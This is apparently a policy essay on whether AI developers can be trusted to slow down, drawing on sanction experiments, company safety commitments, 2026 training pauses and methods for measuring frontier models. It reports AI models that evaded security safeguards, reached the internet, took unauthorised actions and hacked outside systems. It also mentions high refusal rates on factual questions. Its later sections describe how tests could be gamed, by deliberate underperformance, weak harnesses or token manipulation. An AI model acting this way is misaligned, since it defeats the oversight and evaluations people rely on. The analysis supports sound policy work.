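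Two other results in the dissertation matter for regulation. Participants who saw records of an earlier experiment were less reluctant to join a group with punishment, and wasted less on punishing one another. In another experiment, each team had a leader who could choose between rewarding and punishing its members, which is closer to an outside authority. Almost all the leaders began with rewards, but most eventually switched to punishment. Cooperation collapsed in the teams that relied on rewards.

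Gürerk's experiment differs from AI development in how much those who stay outside the rules can affect those inside. In the experiment, freeloaders in the group without sanctions shared only what that group produced, so they could not take anything from the people who had left. An AI developer outside the rules can still sell to the same customers as the developers inside, and a disaster it caused would also harm those inside.

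### When a penalty damages trust

Penalties can also reduce trust. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, argued that a penalty for selfishness suggests to group members that others are selfish. They tested this by removing a sanction that some participants had already experienced. Those participants trusted their group less than people who had never had the sanction. In groups where trust was initially high, the sanction also undermined cooperation.

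This effect, usually called crowding out, probably works partly through lost information. People learn much less about someone who contributes under threat of a fine than about someone who contributes freely. Similarly, a developer that waits 60 days before using a new model because the law requires it shows its rivals nothing about what it would do without the law.

Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009) found a similar effect in two experiments with both rewards and punishments. Cooperation fell significantly once the incentives were gone, and loss of trust helped to explain the fall. A moral appeal raised cooperation as much as the incentives did, and the improvement lasted better. However, the leading AI companies have already heard many moral appeals, and one seems unlikely to have that much effect on a company about to lose its lead.

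Removing a sanction may be difficult. In *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (2005), Mulder and colleagues found that groups which already had a sanction supported it strongly, whatever they were told about how well they were cooperating. Having a sanction also made people more pessimistic about reaching the best result for the group. The researchers concluded that a sanctioning system can create the need for itself.

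Another of their papers, *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas* (2006), is directly relevant to the risk that companies will race on whatever the rules leave out. When participants had a second way to be selfish that the sanction did not cover, the sanction could leave the whole group worse off, especially if they did not expect others to cooperate. Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer add, in *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* (2006), that a sanction may lead people to selfish options they had not considered.

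Sanctions can harm a trusting group if they are later removed, and a distrustful group if they contain a loophole. AI developers look more like the distrustful group. They have less trust to lose, so there is less reason to worry that sanctions will crowd it out, but more reason to worry about badly drafted rules.

### Punishment across 18 societies

*Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) found that punishment increased cooperation most in societies where trust was highest, which suggests that enforcement cannot simply replace trust. The paper combined 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies. All the studies used a similar game, in which members of a small group could contribute to a common fund and then pay to reduce one another's earnings.

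On average, the option to punish raised contributions by 0.77 standard deviations. If contributions followed a bell curve, someone playing with punishment would give more than someone playing without it about 71% of the time. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, and after correcting for this, Balliet and Van Lange estimated the effect at 0.57 standard deviations, or about 66% of the time. Punishment worked better when the same people stayed together and when they played more rounds, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

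They then compared these effects with survey answers on whether most people can be trusted. A society one standard deviation higher in trust tended to have a punishment effect about a third of a standard deviation larger. The link remained after they controlled for national wealth, democracy and several other differences.

| Society | Trust index | Effect of punishment (standard deviations) | Separate estimates |
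|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 166 | 1.12 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 123 | 1.04 | 10 |
| Saudi Arabia | 107 | −0.15 | 1 |
| United States | 59 | 0.81 | 15 |
| Russia | 57 | 0.03 | 7 |
| Israel | 50 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Turkey | 9 | 0.33 | 1 |

Trust explains only part of why punishment works in some societies and not in others. Punishment worked in Israel but had no effect in Russia, although the two have similar levels of trust, and it failed in Saudi Arabia, where trust is high. On its own, trust accounts for only 11% of the variation between studies, and 12 of the 18 societies have only one estimate each.

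In some societies, participants punished people who had contributed more than they had. This can make cooperation worse than having no punishment at all.

### Replacing trust or depending on it

Yamagishi found that distrustful people will pay for penalties, while Balliet and Van Lange found that penalties work better among people who trust each other. Much of this conflict probably comes from who does the punishing. In the studies that Balliet and Van Lange combined, ordinary players had to spend their own money to punish, and the benefit went mostly to others. Each player had to trust that enough of the others would share the work and punish the right people. In Yamagishi's experiment, players paid into a punishment fund, and its target was set automatically.

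A government agency pays its inspectors, so it doesn't need volunteers to enforce the rules. *Exploring undermining cooperation effect* (Mizuno and Shimizu, 2023) cites earlier studies that favour central punishment for this reason. On this reading, low trust between AI companies is a strong argument against asking them to police one another, but not a strong one against a government enforcer.

But when an agency enforces the rules, trust in the agency matters. Mulder and colleagues found that the harm done by sanctions depends partly on whether people trust the authority imposing them. An official could also use safety rules to punish a careful company that has fallen out of favour, much like the players who punished generous contributors.

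The conflict between Gürerk's results and those of Mulder and colleagues may be mostly due to timing. Gürerk measured cooperation while the penalties were in force, and Mulder and colleagues looked at what remained after a penalty was removed. Enforcement may sustain cooperation for years while weakening people's willingness to cooperate without it. That would make it risky to pass an AI safety law that the next administration is likely to repeal, because the companies might trust each other less after the repeal than they did before the law.

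### Not knowing where the danger starts

Companies might hold back without an enforcer if they all feared the same disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with groups who had to contribute enough to avoid crossing a climate threshold. Groups almost always avoided crossing it when they knew where it was, but cooperation collapsed when its location was uncertain. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference.

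In a simplified example of an assurance game, ten players will each lose 15 unless they contribute 50 between them. If the other nine have given 5 each, the last player will want to give 5 too, because doing so avoids a loss of 15.

If the amount needed is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, one more unit from any player reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 0.15 to the player and 1.5 to the group, but the unit costs the player 1. Each player wants the others to contribute but does better by not contributing, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

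If the range is only 45 to 55, each extra unit within it reduces the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. That unit is worth 1.5 to the player who gives it, so cooperation can succeed again. In this example, the dividing line is a range 15 units wide. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted such a line in a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), and found that behaviour changed sharply around it.

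Nobody can say which level of AI capability would be catastrophic, or give reliable odds for different levels. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* describes an experiment on this kind of uncertainty. Every group succeeded when it knew the contribution threshold, but groups did particularly badly when they didn't know even the probabilities of different thresholds. Groups did better when players signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly.

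AI also lacks a safeguard found in the climate game, where players can give more to make up for one who gives too little. If one developer trains a model that is too dangerous, no amount of restraint by the others will undo it.

These experiments are a good argument for legal capability thresholds, even if regulators have to guess where to set them. A company that ignores a vague danger may still respect a published limit if crossing it means losing the right to release its model. The limit can influence the company without matching the true danger point, but it must be below that point to prevent the disaster. An agreement without numerical limits, such as the one OpenAI proposed in November, leaves developers with roughly the same uncertainty about where the danger begins that the players failed to overcome.

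### From small sums to companies

An experiment with a £2 prize cannot show what a company would do for hundreds of billions of dollars. Most participants were young adults playing anonymously for under two hours, while a frontier developer has lawyers, analysts, investors and months to decide. Companies are probably better at calculating risks than the people in the race experiment, but Anthropic's retreat from a unilateral pause suggests that they may be just as likely to follow a competitor's example.

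Crowding out is harder to apply to AI companies, because it requires some inner willingness to cooperate that a penalty can weaken, and a company may not have any. Its employees often do, however. A safety researcher who asks for another month of tests might have a harder time once managers can answer that the model already meets the legal standard, though none of the experiments described here tested this.

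The philosopher Francesco Guala (2010) objects more generally to applying laboratory results outside the laboratory. He accepts that people in experiments will pay to punish and that this raises cooperation, but argues that historical and ethnographic evidence does not show communities relying on individuals to punish at their own expense. The arrangements that last tend to put little burden on those who impose sanctions and to keep the same people dealing with each other. An agency with inspectors can reduce that burden for AI companies, but it cannot guarantee that they will keep dealing with each other if one of them expects to win the race outright.

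The largest gap in these experiments is that they do not test hidden cheating. Players in the race experiment, in Gürerk's groups and in the studies that Balliet and Van Lange combined all learned what the others had done before they had to react. Developers rarely know what their rivals are doing with internal models, so the laboratory results on punishment apply to them only as far as inspectors can detect violations.

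## What AI developers have promised and done

A developer deciding whether to slow down cannot see what its rivals do in private, but it can check whether they kept their earlier promises. The leading companies have made public safety promises since 2023. In 2026, some of them also held back to their own disadvantage.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share what they learned about risks, and to guard the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models against theft. There was no penalty for breaking a commitment, and nobody was responsible for checking that the companies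 kept them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments. A "yes" earned a point and required evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places.

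The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The zeros are poor evidence about actual security, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, a company with good security has reasons not to describe it, and some of the signatories hardly train models. They are better evidence about how much a competitor could find out, which matters for trust because a competitor can't be reassured by precautions it can't confirm.

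High scores are also hard to interpret, because companies had commercial reasons to test their models and publish safety research, and might have done much of it without promising to. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories should report within about six months on what they have done, partly to show whether the promise changed anything.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework that defined intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risk they could not keep below that level. A few more companies joined later.

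Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria, which one of the graders had helped to design, apply the standards of industries with decades of experience to a practice only a few years old.

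Most companies are vague about when they would pause development, using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check. Under OpenAI's framework, "Leadership is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks." A rival reading these documents could rarely establish that a company had broken its commitments, so the promise to stop made in Seoul gives little reassurance.

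Large developers also now have a legal reason to promise less, and in vaguer terms, because California can fine them up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote in their frameworks, not how the companies behaved. A company may be more careful than its framework requires, or it may ignore an excellent framework.

### Clauses that loosen when a rival moves first

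Several companies have safety rules that take their competitors' behaviour into account. In the version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026, Anthropic said it might lower its own required safeguards if a rival pressed ahead without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It also promised to press the US government for regulation if that happened.

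Unlike its second framework, Google DeepMind's third lets the company weigh how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so Meta's model would not meet it if a rival's model already enabled that scenario. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

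The reasoning behind these clauses is reasonable. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a company that withholds the same help protects few people and loses customers. Stelling and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum has made a similar point about fixed thresholds. But the argument is much weaker for loss of control than for information. Once one public model explains how to make a weapon, a second that does so adds little risk. Each additional model that might escape its developer, though, raises the chance that at least one will. If two models each had an independent 5% chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be almost 10%.

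Small increases in risk can also add up when rival developers both have these clauses. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each allows its new model to be 5% riskier than the other's last one. After 20 releases, the risk is more than two and a half times what it was at the start.

Later revisions have mostly made the frameworks harder to check. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances, but by August it had changed this to "may notify". It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that could substantially accelerate AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. It then removed the number and the years. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification from either company for these changes.

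Anthropic made a larger retreat when it dropped its commitment to pause alone, but it published its reasoning at length. A rival could at least read the argument about competitors and judge whether it might lead Anthropic to retreat again. In November, Amodei made a new promise of this kind, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, though only Anthropic can tell whether it believes that.

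In August OpenAI said it would expand its framework to cover training as well as deployment, because models had become dangerous to develop and test internally.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, each company that trains or deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

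1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that problems get fixed.

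The last three layers closely match items that Stelling and colleagues had already graded. The table shows how much the five signatories that train frontier models had put in writing before the accord.

| What the framework promised | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
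| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |

For Google, Meta and xAI in particular, the accord went beyond existing promises, and it will fill real gaps if they carry it out.

The accord has no legal force, however. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed only that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei stressed the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, described what had followed Amodei's first call for oversight as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

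The accord is too recent to be scored as the other two were. Its design also does little to build trust between rivals, because the auditors report to the company's own board, not to its competitors.

### Training pauses in August and September

Companies have also made sacrifices, which should be more informative than the commitments they sign. OpenAI's two-week pause in August was more disruptive than its length suggests. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, and examined each kind of work before letting it resume. On 18 August, many training and evaluation jobs for Astra, its next model, were still waiting. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total.

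A second pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them got round security safeguards and reached the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing TechCrunch, describes several incidents before the pause (*Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”*, 2026). In one, an agent exploited a gap in OpenAI's restrictions to use a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images.

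Rivals could see that Astra was late, but they could not see whether OpenAI's training clusters were idle or know whether OpenAI would also stop for a danger that mainly threatened others.

In their November post, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman argued for shared standards so that a more cautious company would not fall behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, a 2026 summary of the post, explains that a developer has to choose between continuing development and spending more time on safety, and that common rules would give it a clearer idea of what its rivals had to do.

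OpenAI and Anthropic, though fierce rivals, probably slowed parts of their training at about the same time that summer. OpenAI announced its slowdown two weeks before Anthropic disclosed its own at the start of September. After some of its models took unauthorised actions, Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped internal ones, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. In an assurance game, it would have been valuable for each company to know that the other was slowing down.

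OpenAI and Anthropic were each reacting to their own incidents, so it is doubtful that either followed the other. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as only the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. Google, Meta and xAI had not revealed one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

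### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic later delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

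This is a better signal than the summer pauses because Anthropic was not responding to a recent, embarrassing incident. Anthropic also held back the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), which probably affects revenue sooner than delaying a training run does. It is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, a step that a commenter on StanislavKrym's post considered costly too.

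The delay's safety benefit is less clear. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start in January with better methods than it had in November and make up much of the lost time.

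In the same model, the less dramatic measure, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, appears more important. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout the rapid phase of AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland's group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Still, the ranking of the two measures is plausible, because a waiting period delays every new generation of models rather than just one.

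Lifland's estimate weakens the case for treating the delay as evidence of Anthropic's commitment to safety. If six weeks without pretraining set Anthropic back only days in the longer race to automate research, a company with no real interest in safety could accept the same delay. The commercial loss may still be considerable, because some customers who want the best model in spring may go to OpenAI.

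Rivals also cannot confirm that a developer that delays training would otherwise have gone ahead. Developers often postpone training because chips arrive late or an experiment fails, and outsiders cannot distinguish these delays from principled ones. Embedded evaluators might be able to. It is too soon to say whether any competitor will match Anthropic. Altman and Brockman published their own essay within hours, but the pause they cited was the one in September.

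### Letting others look

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says it wants to account for its decisions in public but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some details would help criminals and others, such as how much computing power it uses, would help competitors. So it shows the material to outsiders, who publish evidence and conclusions. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine.

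Rivals can verify this more easily than a pause, because METR has its own reputation to protect and can say publicly if Anthropic shuts it out. When Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks, all 12 companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report without interference. METR's plan to publish its own risk assessments is therefore a real advance, provided Anthropic does not edit the awkward parts. The main drawback is the risk of leaks. Others have made a similar but weaker promise, since the accord requires an outside auditor or evaluator but does not require that they have an employee's access.

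In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran safety tests on each other's public models. They relaxed some external safeguards to make this possible and published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

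A competitor is in some ways an ideal examiner because it has the expertise and a strong reason to look for faults. Since each side could run the tests itself, neither had to take the other's word for the results. But a competitor may also exaggerate what it finds, or go easy in the hope of lenient treatment in return. The tests took few resources and covered models already on sale, but not internal models, where most of the distrust lies. Relations were also fragile. In the same month, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though it kept access open for safety tests.

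Disclosure of accidents has spread faster. Within weeks of OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta had reported their own incidents, and Mascellino counts four disclosed by Anthropic by the end of September. Other developers clearly did follow OpenAI here, but OpenAI's disclosure was hardly voluntary, because Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public. Incidents with an outside victim are also the hardest for a company to hide.

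OpenAI has released some commercially sensitive data too, publishing how its models' perplexity scores have changed over time, which could show rivals how fast the models are improving. But OpenAI computed the scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement, as 凤凰网 points out. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, concedes that the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses some of what models gain from reasoning step by step. Even if the figures were perfect, publishing them could make the race more reckless, as this kind of openness can in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

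### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can spread good behaviour. In his September essay, he described Anthropic's aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete", which he calls a race to the top.

His November essay explains how this is supposed to work. Anthropic adopts some responsible practice and becomes known for it, and job candidates choose the company for that reason. When a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes apply similar pressure, and rivals can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them.

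Frontier developers could plausibly copy one another's safety practices to win recruits, because they compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. This does not require companies to trust one another, since a company can copy a practice without believing anything its rivals say.

The evidence that AI companies compete on the quality of their safety practices is mixed. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and by 2025 there were 12. Other companies were certainly imitating it, though governments had also asked for frameworks. But companies competing on quality should also adopt one another's best practices. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the strongest existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the actual median. On governance it would score 75%, against a median of 20%, even though governance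 should be among the easiest things to copy, since banks have had risk officers and audit committees for decades. Frameworks have spread much further than their best contents, perhaps because recruits notice whether a company has a safety policy but don't read the details.

The more serious objection is that the strategy speeds up the race it is meant to make safer. Amodei says the race to the top works best for whoever is in front, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that by racing to superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic induces others to race too. If even Anthropic's standards are far too low, as he believes, the race gets faster and the precautions still fall short. He also points out that Amodei concedes the strategy works to some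 extent from second place, which weakens the case for leading.

Mowshowitz has a smaller worry that the recruiting story could give rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever Anthropic is proud of.

Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, so evidence is unlikely to settle whether the company sped it up. Amodei now largely agrees with his critics that setting an example is not enough. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen.

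### What the public record leaves out

OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments and Anthropic scored highest on the frameworks. In 2026 these two companies were also at the centre of the most alarming known incidents. According to Axios, the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by their models during hacking tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving an OpenAI model. The incidents show that high scores did not guarantee control, but they can't be used to rank the companies, because a developer that tests more, gives outsiders access and publishes its findings will appear to have more accidents than one that does none of these things.

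A record with no known broken promises is just as ambiguous, because the company may have been careful, promised nothing definite, or broken promises without anyone noticing.

Public documents reveal least about how a company decides when safety and speed conflict. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. No framework or scorecard had revealed this, so competitors learned of it from a newspaper, far too late to take it into account.

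## What inspectors and pre-release tests can detect

To catch a breach, an enforcer would need to know which models a developer is training, how it uses them before release, how capable they are, and whether their safeguards work. Outsiders can study capability and safeguards in a released model, but by then the developer may already have newer ones. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included three internal models, dated August, September and November. It had released none of them, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

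### Counting computing power

The number of arithmetic operations used to train a model is the easiest thing to measure. An inspector can estimate it from the number of processors, their speed and how long they ran, without knowing anything else about the model. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

That threshold now misses some frontier models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN writes that this figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

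In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for the largest models to have used more. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters at a time and trained on about 60 tokens (word fragments) for each of those parameters, or 27 trillion in total. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the total would be about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

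A company can stay within a fixed limit on training operations while its models keep improving, mainly because algorithms get better. Nesov guesses that training methods introduced in 2026 roughly tripled what a developer gets from each operation. If so, a model that used to need 3 × 10^26 operations now needs about 10^26. A company could also get around the limit by training a model in several stages, if the law counts each stage separately.

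McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 on its own had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. If efficiency triples every year, a limit ten times lower offsets about two years of progress. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the change may bring more of its own models under the rules than of theirs. It is still reasonable to use such a threshold to choose which companies to inspect, though it is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

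Inspectors could instead track everything a company does with its processors. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each developer log every job, with its purpose and the processor-hours it used, and that auditors check the log. In the paper's example, capability research takes 66% of a company's computing power without pacing and 20% with it. These logs would support a cap like the one in SB 27 and would also cover internal models. A company could still label capability research as safety work or customer service.

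Dean and Larsen think that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company with 500,000 processors could hide 30,000. Nesov guesses that about 25,000 H100 chips were enough to train an Opus 4 model.

### Measuring prediction

OpenAI's proposed measure is based on how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Suppose two models read the same four tokens, and we record the probability each gave to the correct next token.

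| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 50% | 60% |
| Second token | 25% | 40% |
| Third token | 80% | 90% |
| Fourth token | 10% | 30% |
| Loss (average of −ln p) | 1.15 | 0.68 |
| Perplexity (exponential of the loss) | 3.16 | 1.98 |

Researchers call this average the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Model A predicts each token about as well as if it were guessing among three equally likely tokens, and Model B as if it were guessing between two.

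Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. Progress in prediction, as measured by loss, should therefore reveal the underlying trend better than any list of skills. OpenAI would base its proposed common limits on loss together with other measurements.

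overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These steps are small for such large changes in ability, so a regulator would have to measure them precisely. Even then, no one could tell in advance what a model would be able to do at the next step. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, according to overfeed.news, but doesn't specify which abilities.

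METR, the research institute that investigated the break-in, examined the published data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the old rate, a company whose model scored 0.76 would take almost three years to reach a limit of 0.70. At the new rate, it would take less than five months, leaving little time to write a law.

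The cause of the acceleration is disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the delayed improvements all at once. That explanation fits the timing well, and would mean the faster rate may not last. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range for the acceleration as four to ten times, and adds that measures of the models' capabilities did not speed up as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test used little text. A limit on loss would work the same way whatever the cause, but legislators who expect AI to keep speeding up its own development have more reason to hurry.

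The greater difficulty is that a model's abilities can improve while its loss stays the same. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the post that contained Anthropic's chart, that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Radar Digital and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, report the scores below, which come from an index that Anthropic builds from many capability tests.

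| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical | 130, 133 and 140 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Roughly equal | 127 and 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | GPT-4.5 is better | 137 and 149 |

A company could therefore obey a limit on loss and use its processors for reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns has alignment risks of its own. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as at the overall open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, a perfectly enforced limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it is, particularly once companies can't direct their effort elsewhere.

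Developers could also manipulate the score. Model A's total loss over the four tokens was 4.6. If its developer divided the same passage into five tokens and the total stayed the same, the average would drop from 1.15 to 0.92 without any change in the model's predictions. Dividing by the number of characters would avoid this. Companies usually want their models to look good, but a company near the limit wants its model to look worse. It could remove text resembling the test from its training data, or submit an earlier version of the model. An inspector would need to choose the text, keep it secret and test the model in use.

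### Testing what a model can do

Task-based tests measure a model's abilities directly, and their scores reflect gains from reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. For example, an examiner asks the model to repair software or reproduce a research result, then scores the outcome. METR summarises a model's results on many such tasks as a time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes about half the time.

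In August 2025, METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5 put that horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 it was at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks, according to an Anthropic essay reposted by 53AI. Once a model completes almost every task, the test can't distinguish it from a stronger one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A legal threshold based on a fixed set of tasks would stop being useful just as models became more dangerous.

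High scores can also overstate a model's ability. In March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular coding test (METR, *Notes*).

A company can look compliant by testing its model in a weak harness, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told a conference that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A developer could keep its best harness for its own researchers and give examiners an ordinary one. It could also train the submitted version to do badly on the tested skills, or spread dangerous abilities across several models that each stay below the threshold.

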